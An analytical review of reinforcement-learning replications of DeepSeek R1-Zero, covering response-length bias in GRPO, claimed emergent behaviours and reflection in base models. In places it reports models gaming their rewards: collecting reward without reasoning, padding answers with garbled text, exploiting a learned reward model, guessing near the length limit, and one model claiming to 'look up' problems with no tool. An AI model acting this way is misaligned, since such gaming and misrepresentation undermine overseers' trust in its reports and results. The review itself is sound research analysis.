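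Zeng and colleagues also tested DeepSeek's reason for skipping supervised fine-tuning. They first fine-tuned Mistral-24B on about 15,000 short worked solutions, for either 100 or 500 steps, and then applied the usual reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned versions started ahead but finished with lower accuracy than the plain base model, and verification and backtracking became less common. More fine-tuning widened the gap. Because the reward stayed the same and only the starting point changed, the comparison shows fairly directly that a model's earlier habits affect what reinforcement learning can bring out. It also supports the idea that fine-tuning on tidy solutions trains a model not to reconsider.

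### Longer responses without better reasoning

In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, responses lengthened for nine of the ten models. Early reports often treated such growth as a sign of deeper reasoning, but Mistral-7B's extra text was often incoherent and mixed several languages, and many of its responses were cut off at the length limit. Its average score still rose, mostly because its score on the school word problems went from 21.2% to 75.0%.

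The same model did worse as the training problems got harder. On the hardest set, its responses grew longer but no more accurate, and training eventually broke down. Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, ended up with lower accuracy and shorter responses when the problems were easier. Both results would be expected with GRPO, because a group of rollouts that are all wrong or all right gives GRPO no training signal. When a recipe fails on one base model, the reason may therefore be only that the questions were too hard or too easy for that model.

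In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that response length did not reliably track accuracy on a different task. They used knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which some people always tell the truth, the rest always lie, and the solver must work out which are which from their statements. A program can generate any number of these puzzles, each with a single correct answer. After training on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven people, a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 19% to 89%. On eight-person puzzles, which were not in its training, accuracy rose from 1% to 67%. Its responses grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000 in the first thousand training steps.

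Accuracy and response length don't always rise together. Xie and colleagues compared two runs that used the same algorithm and base model. In one, accuracy improved while responses became slightly shorter. In the other, responses kept growing while accuracy stayed flat. The runs differed in their settings and in the difficulty of the puzzles, so we can't tell from this comparison what makes responses grow.

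The main *Logic-RL* run provides limited evidence about outcome rewards. It started from an instruction-tuned Qwen model, so it wasn't zero RL, although Xie and colleagues found nearly identical training curves when they started from a base model. They also rewarded format and repeatedly revised the reward rules after the model found ways to collect reward without reasoning. The final rules required genuine reasoning in the thinking section, so they applied to the steps as well as the answer.

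### Sudden or gradual

DeepSeek's "aha moment" suggests that the model changes at a particular point in training. Among open replications, the closest thing to such a point appears in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The team, from the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University, trained Qwen2.5 base models of four sizes on about 129,000 mathematics and reasoning problems. They used PPO instead of GRPO, dropped the penalty for moving away from a reference model, and rewarded only correct answers.

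Scores on the 2024 AIME rose sharply with model size, from 1.0% at 0.5 billion parameters to 3.5% at 1.5 billion, 17.9% at 7 billion and 48.1% at 32 billion. DeepSeek reported 47.0% from its own training on the same 32-billion-parameter base, so this is a fairly close replication by another team. Hu and colleagues say they needed a tenth of the training steps, but each of their steps used 8,192 rollouts, against 512 in the R1-Zero run. The amount of data seems to matter too. Zeng and colleagues got 27.2% from the same base model with about 8,000 problems, although their algorithm was also different.

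Around step 680, reward and response length both began to rise faster. Hu and colleagues read outputs from before and after, and found more pronounced reflection in the later ones. They don't connect the acceleration with any change in settings, which makes it easier to interpret than the late surge of "wait" in R1-Zero. They leave it unexplained and write that it needs further study.

They also found that, throughout training, correct responses containing words such as "wait" or "recheck" were longer than average. They interpret this as the model using more thinking time to reach the right answer. But a longer text is more likely to contain any given word, so we would expect much the same result even if the reflective words didn't help.

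Xie and colleagues looked for a sudden change and didn't find one. Words such as "check" and "verify" became steadily more common over 1,800 steps. The model was already reflecting and exploring alternatives at step 10, after about 80 puzzles (eight per step). The instruction-tuned model they started from probably had these habits already, since ten small updates are very unlikely to create them from nothing. Xie and colleagues, however, describe the model's hesitation as absent from pre-training.

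### A model that writes its own questions

People supplied the questions in all of these runs. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a procedure in which the base model writes the questions as well as answering them. The model proposes a short program and an input for it. The system runs the program and stores it with its input and output, unless the program has invalid syntax, does something unsafe or gives different outputs on different runs. When the model writes new tasks, its prompt includes earlier ones as examples.

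Each stored program can be used to make three kinds of task. In a deduction task, the model predicts the output from the program and its input. In an abduction task, it is given the program and an output and must find an input that produces that output. In an induction task, it writes the program from example inputs and outputs and a short description. Running the code shows whether an answer is right, so nobody needs to prepare a reference solution.

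This removes one human contribution to R1-Zero, the choice of questions. People still chose the types of task and the rules for accepting a program, and training still starts from a pre-trained model, as it did for R1-Zero.

### One trillion parameters

The 2025 replications used models far smaller than DeepSeek's. In *Ring-Zero* (July 2026), Tang, Cao and colleagues, mostly from Renmin University of China and Ant Group, applied zero RL to a much larger base model, with one trillion parameters, of which it uses 63 billion for each token. For comparison, they also trained a model from the same family with 104 billion parameters, of which it uses 7.4 billion per token.

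The first stage resembles the R1-Zero run, with 16 rollouts per question and one point each for accuracy and format. The later stages are closer to the training of R1. In the next stage, which Tang and colleagues call self-distillation, they collect the shortest correct solution to each question, ask the model to remove anything redundant, and fine-tune the original base model on the result. A second round of reinforcement learning then raises accuracy further. A third trains the model to work within a short, medium or long limit, depending on the prompt.

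| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104B model, first stage | 71.2% | 63.5% | 65.3% |
| 104B model, fine-tuned on solutions from an RL-trained model | 86.2% | 77.2% | 78.0% |
| 1T model, first stage | 89.1% | 83.3% | 84.2% |
| 1T model, after self-distillation | 92.3% | 87.3% | 88.1% |
| 1T model, after second RL stage | 93.5% | 91.6% | 92.5% |
| 1T model, after third RL stage (longest mode) | 93.2% | 91.0% | 91.4% |

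Only the first-stage rows are zero RL in the strict sense. At that stage, the larger model solved about 25 of the 30 problems in the 2026 AIME on an average attempt, and the smaller one about 20. The larger model reached its score in 3,600 steps, while the smaller one took 5,200. By mid-2026 the larger model's first-stage score was good but not exceptional, since the leading models in Tang and colleagues' comparison scored between 89.8% and 98.3% on the same contest.

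Tang and colleagues conclude that zero RL can achieve more with larger models. That seems likely, since Hu and colleagues' results show the same ordering by size, and DeepSeek's attempts on small models failed. How much more is harder to say, because Tang and colleagues did one main run per size and their main comparison has no scores for the two base models. Some of the 19-point gap may have existed before training.

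In the second row of the table, fine-tuning on another model's solutions took the 104-billion-parameter model to 78.0%, well above what it reached through its own trial and error. So it was large enough to reason much better than it had learned to on its own. At least part of the advantage of a bigger base model may be that it more often produces solutions worth rewarding.

### Five behaviours

Tang and colleagues report that the trillion-parameter model developed five behaviours spontaneously. They print examples of each, and some are worth checking.

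Anthropomorphic asides are remarks a person might make while working. The model writes that it may be having a "brain fart", or that it will "wing it", and it heads one section "Genius Idea". In that section it writes that it has heard of a chessboard puzzle before, and proposes solving the puzzle in two moves by flipping the colours of one row and one column. If the goal is a board of a single colour, as the excerpt suggests, this can't work, because the rest of the board stays chequered.

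Tang and colleagues use "structured format" to mean numbered steps with headings and intermediate summaries. In their example, a university-level probability problem, the model simplifies a formula, derives the correct answer and then confirms that the result equals 1 where it must.

Self-verification means going back over a result. The model calculates the volume of liquid in a horizontal cylindrical tank, then compares its answer with a standard formula and with a second method. This answer is also correct, so the checks only confirmed it. One check begins with the model "looking up similar problems", although Tang and colleagues describe no search tool. The model presumably produced the formula from memory but wrote as if it were consulting a reference.

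Parallel reasoning means trying more than one approach before settling on an answer. In the printed example, a bride standing at the entrance of a church steps towards it for each red rose she receives and away from it for each white one, with ten of each in random order. The response starts with the condition that she must get ten steps ahead to enter, but later works out only the chance that she is ever ahead of her starting point. A second approach, using a known formula, supports its answer of 10/11 but doesn't expose the change of question. The answer is correct for the later condition. Under the original one, all ten red roses would have to come before any white one, and the chance of that is 1 in 184,756.

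Tang and colleagues call it "context anxiety" when a model gives up on a long calculation and guesses as the length limit approaches. In one example, the model has to count the triangles in a 10-by-10 grid with one diagonal drawn. It mentions the time it has invested, says it will make an educated guess, and answers 20. The correct number is 110. Each triangle needs one of the 11 horizontal lines, one of the 11 vertical lines and the diagonal, which gives 121 combinations. In 11 of these, the three lines meet at a single point, so they form no triangle.

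### How spontaneous the behaviours were

Of the five, context anxiety has the clearest link to the reward. A response that reaches the length limit before it finishes gets no points, while one that stops in time and guesses gets a point for format and another if the guess is correct. Training should therefore favour guessing over reaching the limit, whether or not the model feels anything. However, the printed example doesn't include the response's length, so a reader can't tell whether it was near the limit.

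Tang and colleagues instead call the asides "corpus-induced artifacts" and suggest that the model picked them up from forum discussions and other informal reasoning in its pre-training text. This is surely right, since rewarding correct answers would not by itself produce the phrase "brain fart". But people on the same forums also check their results and try second approaches. Pre-training could therefore have supplied the self-verification as well as the asides, and reinforcement learning could have made both more common.

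The prompt affects how structured the model's solutions are. Tang and colleagues say the model had no formatting instructions beyond "reason step by step", but even that small hint makes headings such as "Step 1" much less surprising. The self-distillation stage also edits the solutions for concision before the model learns from them. Tang and colleagues don't say which stage their printed examples come from, so this editing may partly explain why some are neat.

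The developers also limited the length of the model's responses. The limit began at about 4,000 tokens and doubled every 800 steps until it reached 64,000. For the first stage of training, they chose an objective that encourages longer responses. In their experiments, responses lengthened to use the tokens available. As with R1-Zero, the developers' choices helped determine when long, self-correcting responses became possible.

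The method of scoring correctness also changed during training. At first, fixed rules compared the final answer with a reference. When the problems became too hard for that, Tang and colleagues used another language model as the judge, and gave it both the response and the reference answer. The judge was meant to decide only whether the answer was right, but a confident or orderly presentation could have affected its decisions, and the paper includes no test for this. It is also unclear at which step the switch took place, and therefore whether it affected the first-stage scores.

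The evidence for the five behaviours is a set of selected examples, much like DeepSeek's "aha moment" excerpt. Tang and colleagues don't report what share of responses contain each behaviour, how those shares changed during training, or how often the base model shows the same behaviours. Zeng and colleagues' work on much smaller models is more informative here because it includes counts from before and after training.

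Tang and colleagues had to add a hand-designed reward to get structured formatting and enough self-verification from their 104-billion-parameter model, which makes "spontaneous" harder to defend as a general description. Their larger model didn't need this help. They see this as a case of the "bitter lesson", the idea that general methods with enough computation eventually beat human design. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Mistral-24B began to verify its work when rewarded only for correctness. Perhaps GPT-4o counted brief checks that Tang and colleagues would not have considered good enough, or perhaps Mistral-24B and the 104-billion-parameter model were first trained on different text.

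Tang and colleagues write that zero RL can only build on knowledge from pre-training, which they call a "rigid upper bound". That fits poorly with their statement elsewhere that the model discovers these strategies "from scratch". In their tests with 1,024 attempts per problem, the gains came early and then levelled off, which suggests something in between.

### What OpenAI reports about o3

Company reports on commercial models describe similar behaviour but give much less detail about its origin. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (February 2025), OpenAI described how its o3 model checks solutions to programming contest problems when they are hard to verify. It often writes a second program that is slow but simple enough to trust, then compares the outputs of the two. For an earlier system that entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, OpenAI's engineers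 had designed a procedure by hand for generating, testing and selecting solutions. OpenAI reported that o3 did better without such a procedure and had learned its own way of checking through reinforcement learning.

This behaviour is more impressive than writing a paragraph that begins with "wait", because the check involves running code, so a wrong program can produce a visible disagreement that the model has to deal with. As with o1, OpenAI hasn't disclosed the training mix, including whether the model learned from worked solutions first, so this is weaker evidence about outcome rewards than any of the open replications.

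Contest programmers routinely compare a fast program's output with a brute-force one's, and tutorials explain how. The base model may have done this occasionally before reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning examples may have demonstrated it, or a reward for passing hidden tests may have made a rare behavior regular. Any of these would produce the same transcripts. To tell them apart, a researcher would need samples from the base model or a second run with one part of the training changed. Anyone can download Mistral-24B and count how often it checks its work before reinforcement learning, but OpenAI has released neither o3 nor its base model.

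## Length, mixed languages and loopholes: effects of the training objective

The formula that converts rewards into updates depends on response length, and it can make responses longer or shorter whether or not the extra text helps. Growing responses therefore may not mean that a model is learning to think for longer, though researchers often interpret them that way. *DeepSeek-R1*, for example, presents the growth in R1-Zero's responses as the model naturally learning to use "more thinking time". Longer responses do leave room for checks and second attempts.

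### How the original formula treats long answers

The original GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath*, averages over the tokens within each rollout before averaging over the group. Without the clip and the penalty term, it maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\rho_{i,t}$$

Here $L_i$ is the number of tokens in rollout $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability ratio for its $t$-th token. Each token's update is therefore weighted by the advantage divided by the rollout's length.

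Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argued that this division distorts training. Take the earlier example in which 4 of 16 rollouts are correct, so each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Each token gets −0.0058 in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, but only −0.00058 in one of 1,000 tokens. Training therefore pushes down the tokens of the short wrong answer ten times harder, including the token that ends the response. If two correct answers have these lengths, training pushes up the tokens of the short one ten times harder. Wrong answers should therefore get longer and correct ones shorter, even when length makes no difference to accuracy.

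These drifts pull the average length in opposite directions, so the net change should depend on how often the model is right. Early in training, most attempts at hard questions fail, and failed responses are the ones that drift longer. Reward is usually rising at the same time, so a plot could show length and accuracy increasing together even if the extra length did nothing to improve accuracy.

Liu and colleagues also object to dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. When 8 of 16 rollouts are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, but when only one is correct, it is about 0.24. The division therefore roughly doubles the harder question's weight relative to the other. Questions that the model almost always gets right gain weight in the same way. This changes which questions influence training most, but does not directly affect response length.

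Their corrected objective, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), drops both divisions:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{C}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\rho_{i,t}$$

The constant $C$ is the same for every rollout and can be the maximum response length. The justification is that training aims to increase the expected reward. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to the weights contains that sum without dividing it by length. Subtracting the group's mean reward reduces noise without changing the direction of the average update. In the example group, apart from the constant, every token in a correct rollout gets +0.75 and every token in a wrong one gets −0.25, whatever the rollout's length.

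To test the correction, Liu and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In both runs, responses lengthened as reward rose. Once reward began to level off, responses kept growing under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers and was about as accurate. The team saw the same difference in length with a small Llama model that had received extra mathematical pre-training.

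The early growth in length remained after the correction, so it may reflect longer reasoning that earns more reward. That explanation is less plausible for the later growth. However, Dr. GRPO removes two divisions at once, so comparing the runs can't show how much each one mattered.

Some of the replications may have the same problem. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO and found that all five divided the loss by response length, although PPO's formula doesn't. The five included the code for *Open-Reasoner-Zero* and for SimpleRL-Zero, an earlier project by Zeng and colleagues. Some of the growth in response length in these runs may therefore come from the code rather than from the model learning to think for longer.

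It is less clear whether the criticism applies to R1-Zero itself. The objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* uses the probability of the whole response and doesn't divide by length. Taken literally, it treats length more like Dr. GRPO than the original GRPO, but DeepSeek may just have used compact notation. Elsewhere, DeepSeek notes that PPO usually accumulates the penalty for moving away from the reference model token by token, which may discourage long responses, while GRPO adds the penalty separately. So what looks like a model choosing to think longer may partly result from an algorithm that doesn't discourage long responses.

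### Two papers that blame opposite choices

Tang and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Ring-Zero*. In the first stage of training, they used a loss that sums over all tokens without dividing by length, because base models tend to write short responses and they wanted longer ones. They compared this with an averaged loss, which divides by length, on their 104-billion-parameter model. Responses grew substantially with the summed loss and stayed about the same length with the averaged one. They switched to the averaged loss for the second stage to remove what they call a mathematical bias toward longer responses.

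Liu and colleagues attribute the excessive growth in length to dividing by length, while Tang and colleagues attribute it to not doing so. The table shows both rules applied to the example group. The advantages remain +1.73 and −0.58 because Tang and colleagues still divide by the standard deviation.

| Rollout | Averaged: each token | Averaged: whole response | Summed: each token | Summed: whole response |
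|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +0.0173 | +1.73 | +1.73 | +173 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +0.00173 | +1.73 | +1.73 | +1,730 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.0058 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −58 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.00058 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −580 |

Liu and colleagues consider individual tokens under the averaged loss, where each token in a long wrong answer is penalized less than each token in a short one. Tang and colleagues consider whole responses under the summed loss, where a long correct answer gets ten times the total push of a short one. They are right about this, but they leave out the case in the last row, where a long wrong answer gets ten times the push in the other direction. The summed loss should therefore lengthen responses when longer ones succeed more often, and shorten them when longer ones fail more often.

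In *Balanced Aggregation*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) derive that, under the summed loss, the weight of correct rollouts relative to wrong ones is proportional to the ratio of their average lengths. If correct rollouts average 1,500 tokens and wrong ones 500, the correct ones count three times as much, and if the lengths are reversed, they count a third as much. Averaging the loss within each response restores the balance between correct and wrong rollouts, but gives each token in a long response less influence.

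Both experiments could therefore be right. If wrong answers in small models tend to be longer than right ones, summing restrains length because it penalises those long answers in full. Some other results fit this assumption. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO wrote much longer responses when it was wrong than when it was right. *R²PO* (2026) reports a smaller effect on 100 school word problems. After 100 steps of GRPO, the average wrong answer had grown from 281 tokens to 295, while correct ones stayed at about 212. Liu and colleagues predict such an increase, but 14 tokens on so few problems is weak evidence for it.

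In Tang and colleagues' larger model, longer attempts may have succeeded more often, particularly since training began with a tight length limit. Summing would then favour longer responses. Their comparison tracks the average length of all responses, so it doesn't test this explanation. The average could also have stayed flat under the other loss because wrong answers lengthened while correct ones shortened, as Liu and colleagues' argument allows. Plotting the lengths of correct and wrong answers separately would help to settle the question.

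Two meanings of "bias" add to the confusion. Liu and colleagues call an update biased if on average it points away from the direction that raises expected reward. The summed loss is unbiased in this sense, at least in the form they recommend. Huang and colleagues call any systematic tilt a bias, including the tilt towards whichever side has longer responses. An unbiased update can still be noisy. *VL Norm* (2025) shows that the variance of a response's contribution to the update grows in proportion to its length, so a few very long responses can dominate a batch. Developers who divide by length are partly trying to control this noise.

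Neither summing nor averaging the loss over tokens clearly produces better reasoning. Huang and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on two sets of mathematics problems, changing only how the loss combined tokens. The summed loss reached the higher peak accuracy in three of the four comparisons, but the gap was never more than about 1.3 percentage points. By the last training step, the averaged loss was ahead in three of the four, by up to 2.7 points. These small differences suggest that a developer could change how the loss treats length without much effect on accuracy.

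The training questions also affect response length. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), a Qwen model that can process images wrote shorter and shorter responses when trained on one set of questions, but longer ones when a set of mathematics problems was added and the algorithm stayed the same. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), response length fell almost to zero during training with plain GRPO on questions about sound recordings. A correct answer with no working can earn the full reward for correctness, so if a model can guess well enough without reasoning, the reward does not encourage it to write any.

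### Longer answers to problems already solved

Tang and colleagues found that responses kept growing even for simple questions that the model answered correctly at the first attempt, so the extra thought that hard problems require does not fully explain the growth. They call this "length inertia", and say the model learns that writing more is a safer way to collect reward.

The reward doesn't explain why answers to easy questions get longer, because it depends only on accuracy and format. When the loss is summed over tokens, a longer response produces a larger update, but not a larger reward. If every rollout on an easy question gets full marks, that question contributes nothing to the update, so whatever makes its answers longer must come from training on other questions.

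The measurement also has a problem, because Tang and colleagues seem to have selected the solved questions batch by batch. As the model improved and the training data became harder, the questions it got right at once would have become harder too, and might have needed longer answers.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, avoided this by choosing at the start a fixed set of problems that the model already solved in every attempt. Responses still grew longer, on both training problems and held-out test problems. This happened with GRPO's averaged loss, so summing the loss over tokens can't be the only cause.

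Wu and colleagues also counted words such as "however" and "wait". These became more common on both easy and hard problems, with a bigger increase on the hard ones. The team argues that because the same weights handle both, habits strengthened by hard problems spread to easy ones. Once the model writes "wait", it tends to begin more reasoning whether or not it needs to. This explanation is plausible, but the counts show only that reflective words and length rose together. Supervised fine-tuning on the same base model also lengthened its answers to easy problems, which suggests that the spillover isn't specific to reinforcement learning.

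A model can use more reflective words because they help on some problems, and then also use them on easy problems where they do nothing. DeepSeek's word count combines both uses, so a rise in the total doesn't show how much of the added reflection helps.

Raising the length limit can give a model room it needs, but it may also make responses longer with little benefit. In another test on the 104-billion-parameter model, Tang and colleagues capped responses at either 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. Under the higher limit, average responses were nearly twice as long, but reward was only slightly higher. By contrast, when DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's limit, accuracy jumped along with length.

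The three modes of the final *Ring-Zero* model show where extra length does pay:

| Mode | Average tokens used | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,353 | 68.8% |
| Medium | 8,085 | 90.8% |
| High | 20,817 | 91.4% |

Increasing the length from about 2,400 tokens to 8,100 added 22 points, while the next 12,700 tokens added 0.6. The last gain might have been larger with better training, since Tang and colleagues say they lacked good examples of very long reasoning and that training the three modes together held back the longest mode. Length is still more than an artefact of the formula, because the first few thousand tokens improve results a great deal on problems like these.

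Training can also make responses much shorter without hurting accuracy. Wu and colleagues started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's solutions. When every sampled response to a question was correct, they cut off any that were unusually long and scored them again, so a response that hadn't reached its answer before the cutoff lost its reward. After this training, with a limit of 8,000 tokens, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 30.0% to 52.2%, while its average response fell from 15,498 tokens to 5,151.

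The cuts may not be the only reason the responses got shorter. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) points out that models trained under a short limit may learn to produce short responses regardless of how the reward treats length. Cutting can also reduce accuracy. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, Wu and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model dropped from 72.4% to 65.3% on the same test, so at least some of the space it lost had been useful.

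### Garbled text, mixed languages and learned rewards

The clearest case of responses growing longer without more reasoning comes from a test of the format reward. Tang and colleagues compared two versions of this reward on their 104-billion-parameter model. The looser version required tags only around the reasoning. The stricter one also required tags around the answer, and the response had to stop immediately afterwards. Under the looser version, responses quickly grew longer but reward didn't improve, and the team found endless garbled text after the answer. The stricter version prevented this.

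Tang and colleagues describe this as the model exploiting the loose format, but the garbage itself was neither rewarded nor penalized. A correct answer followed by pages of nonsense got the same reward as a correct answer alone, and whenever such a rollout had a positive advantage, the update strengthened the nonsense along with the solution. Base models often fail to stop when they should, and the looser rule did nothing to correct that. Someone who saw only the length curve might have concluded that the model was learning to think.

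This is stronger evidence that incentives shape behaviour than anything DeepSeek reported about reflection. Tang and colleagues changed one rule and the model behaved differently. Supporting claim 3 requires this kind of comparison, which DeepSeek lacked for "wait". But in the same experiment, training strengthened text that had nothing to do with solving the problem, because that text appeared in responses that scored well. Reflective passages could spread in the same way without improving the answers.

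R1-Zero's mixing of Chinese and English was also unintended. DeepSeek suggests that it came from the pre-training text, which was mostly in those two languages. The reward did not depend on language, so switching halfway through a solution carried no penalty.

R1's language reward was the proportion of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a test of this reward on a separate 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the same kind of examples as R1. Language consistency fell steadily during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were about the same either way, but programming scores were slightly lower with the reward.

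Without the language reward, mixing became more common during reinforcement learning, so pre-training isn't the whole explanation. Switching languages may help the model, perhaps because some ideas are shorter or more familiar to it in one of them. The small loss in programming is consistent with that, but any additional requirement might have caused a similar loss, and the unchanged mathematics scores give the idea little support. The mixing may instead have been harmless drift that the original reward did not penalize. In either case, the language reward made R1 easier to read but did not make it better at solving problems.

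Learned rewards are easier to exploit than a check of the final answer. To train R1 to be helpful, DeepSeek built a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. DeepSeek trained it on 66,000 pairs of responses, keeping the preferred and rejected ones at similar lengths so that it wouldn't learn to favour longer text. But when DeepSeek trained a language model against this reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning.

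R1-Zero's training avoided this failure because it used no learned reward models. A model has much less to exploit when its final answer is matched against a reference, so R1-Zero's rise in mathematics scores is more trustworthy than a rise in a learned reward would be. But the matching checks only the final result, so a correct answer gets the same reward whether the reasoning before it is sound, repetitive or in two languages.

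*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes a model that wrote longer responses because its learned reward favoured them. GRPO training on human preferences doubled the average response of Qwen3-8B from 1,171 tokens to 2,343 on a test of general chat quality. A modified method that rescales the reward to discourage unnecessary length raised the model's score on the same test from 77.2 to 92.8 with an average response of 1,178 tokens, so almost none of the extra text was needed for the improvement.

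## How much the base model already does

Claim 2, that reflection was absent or rare before reinforcement learning, can be tested without training anything. Liu and colleagues began sampling from base models within weeks of R1-Zero's release and found reflection in nearly every one they tried, eventually including DeepSeek-V3-Base. So reflection wasn't absent, but it's harder to say whether it was rare, because the count depends on the prompt, what the researcher accepts as reflection, and how many answers the model gives.

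### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, gave 500 MATH questions to base models from several developers. Each model answered every question eight times at each of ten temperatures (a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens), for a total of 40,000 responses per model. The team searched the responses for phrases such as "recheck", "rethink" and "let's try again", and people verified that the phrases signalled reflection. The team left out "wait" because a base model may write it in invented or off-topic text without reconsidering anything.

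Qwen2.5 models used reflective phrases most often, and reflection was more common at higher temperatures. DeepSeek-Math-7B and Microsoft's Rho-Math-7B also used them, but Llama-3.1-8B did not. Liu and colleagues concluded that the aha moment appears "at epoch 0", before the first pass through the training data. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) infers from this that reflection alone can't define an aha moment, and examines the human-sounding tone of remarks like R1-Zero's.

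The February test didn't include V3-Base, the model R1-Zero started from. In March the same team ran V3-Base on 500 MATH questions with DeepSeek's own prompt template, and it too reflected on a fair number of them. In one response about Pascal's triangle, it wrote that it was overthinking and should try again. In another, it wrote "Aha!" when it found an identity it could use. This fits DeepSeek's statement that the pre-training text contained a lot of reasoning.

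R1-Zero reflected more often than V3-Base on the same questions, but it also wrote much longer responses. Liu and colleagues found that its correct answers averaged 4,965 characters, against 621 for V3-Base, an eightfold difference. DeepSeek's count of reflective words rose five- to sevenfold, so longer responses alone could account for that rise, although the two measurements may not cover the same questions.

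### How the counts can mislead

For the March tests, Liu and colleagues searched for a short list of phrases and also asked GPT-4o-mini to judge each response. Both methods made mistakes. In one response, the model describes trying values in an equation and says to increase the value and "check again" if one fails. The phrase search counted this as reflection, although "check again" only describes a loop. In another, the model needs a number divisible by both 3 and 4. It tries 496, finds that 3 doesn't divide it, and moves on to 492. GPT-4o-mini classified this as reflection, but Liu and colleagues disagreed. To filter out such cases, they used each method to check the other.

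A strict list can also miss real reflection. The February search found nothing in Llama-3.1-8B, but in March the team reported that Llama models often wrote "think again". They suspect each model family picks up its own phrases from its pre-training text. If so, a list that works well for Qwen may undercount reflection in Llama.

The way the March results count reflection can also make it look common when few responses contain it. A question counts as reflective if at least one of eight responses to it contains reflection. If only 5% of a model's responses did, independently of one another, about 34% of questions would still count, since 1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34.

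Prompts can change a base model's behaviour drastically. Liu and colleagues tested two Qwen2.5-Math models with different prompts and averaged their scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1-Zero template | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Four worked examples, then the question | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| Qwen's own template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| The question alone | 33.1% | 38.2% |

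The larger model solved almost none of the problems with DeepSeek's template but more than a third when given only the question. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pre-trained these models on questions joined to their answers, which would make them more like fine-tuned models than the word "base" suggests. By contrast, V3-Base without a template was the least likely of the models they tested to answer the question instead of just continuing the text.

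The choice of prompt also affects how much reinforcement learning seems to improve a model. Liu and colleagues trained the smaller model with three of these prompts, and each time its average reached about 40%, given suitable training questions. That is about 32 points above its starting score with DeepSeek's template, but only about 7 above its starting score with the question alone. Most of the larger gain comes from undoing the harm that an unfamiliar prompt did. Such a prompt might also hide a habit of reflection, so a low count with one template is weak evidence that the habit is rare. Qwen Pilot (2026), a group at Alibaba, reports that reasoning is also more stable during training when the prompts resemble the text the model learned from earlier.

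### Self-correction during pre-training

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), by the company Essential AI, examines when the ability to correct mistakes first appears. OLMo-2, an open project, publishes copies of its models saved partway through pre-training. The team tested 40 of these checkpoints, from models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters.

Waiting for a model to reflect unprompted is inefficient, so the team gave each checkpoint a problem and a chain of thought containing a deliberate mistake that led to a wrong answer. They then added the word "Wait," and let the model continue. A 7-billion-parameter checkpoint trained on only 198 billion tokens wrote that it had forgotten the cow, and gave a new answer of 8. In a harder version of the test, the mistaken reasoning was the model's own.

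There were six sets of problems, covering mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge, so 40 checkpoints made 240 combinations. The models corrected at least one planted mistake in 231 combinations, and at least one of their own in 154. One success is a low bar, since the largest set has 9,070 problems. (The paper at one point describes the 154 as about 64% of "task attempts", but it is 64% of combinations.)

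As pre-training continued, models corrected more of the planted mistakes. The correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of pre-training compute averaged 0.76 across the six sets. It was weaker for the models' own mistakes, ranging from 0.09 to 0.69. The questions in that test were hard for the models by design, because the team had kept only those that every checkpoint of a given size got wrong.

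To detect reflection, the team used DeepSeek-V3 to judge whether each response openly acknowledged an error. Measured against human labels, its positive judgements were right 95–100% of the time, but it found only 61–76% of the real cases, so it undercounts. The team's other category, "implicit reflection", probably overcounts, because it includes every correct answer with no open acknowledgement. A model that ignored the planted reasoning and solved the problem from scratch would also count as reflecting.

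Every chain of thought in the test contains a mistake, so a model that always expressed doubt after "Wait," would score perfectly on acknowledging errors, even if it couldn't tell good reasoning from bad. Including some correct chains of thought would have exposed this. The accuracy results are more reliable, since a model can't reach the right answer just by expressing doubt.

The team also varied the prompt on one set of school problems. Without "Wait,", models still recovered more often as pre-training went on, but mostly without mentioning the error. With "Wait, I made a mistake", they recovered much more often. With "Wait," alone, responses that acknowledged the error did about as well as those given the explicit hint, and the rest did about as well as those given no hint.

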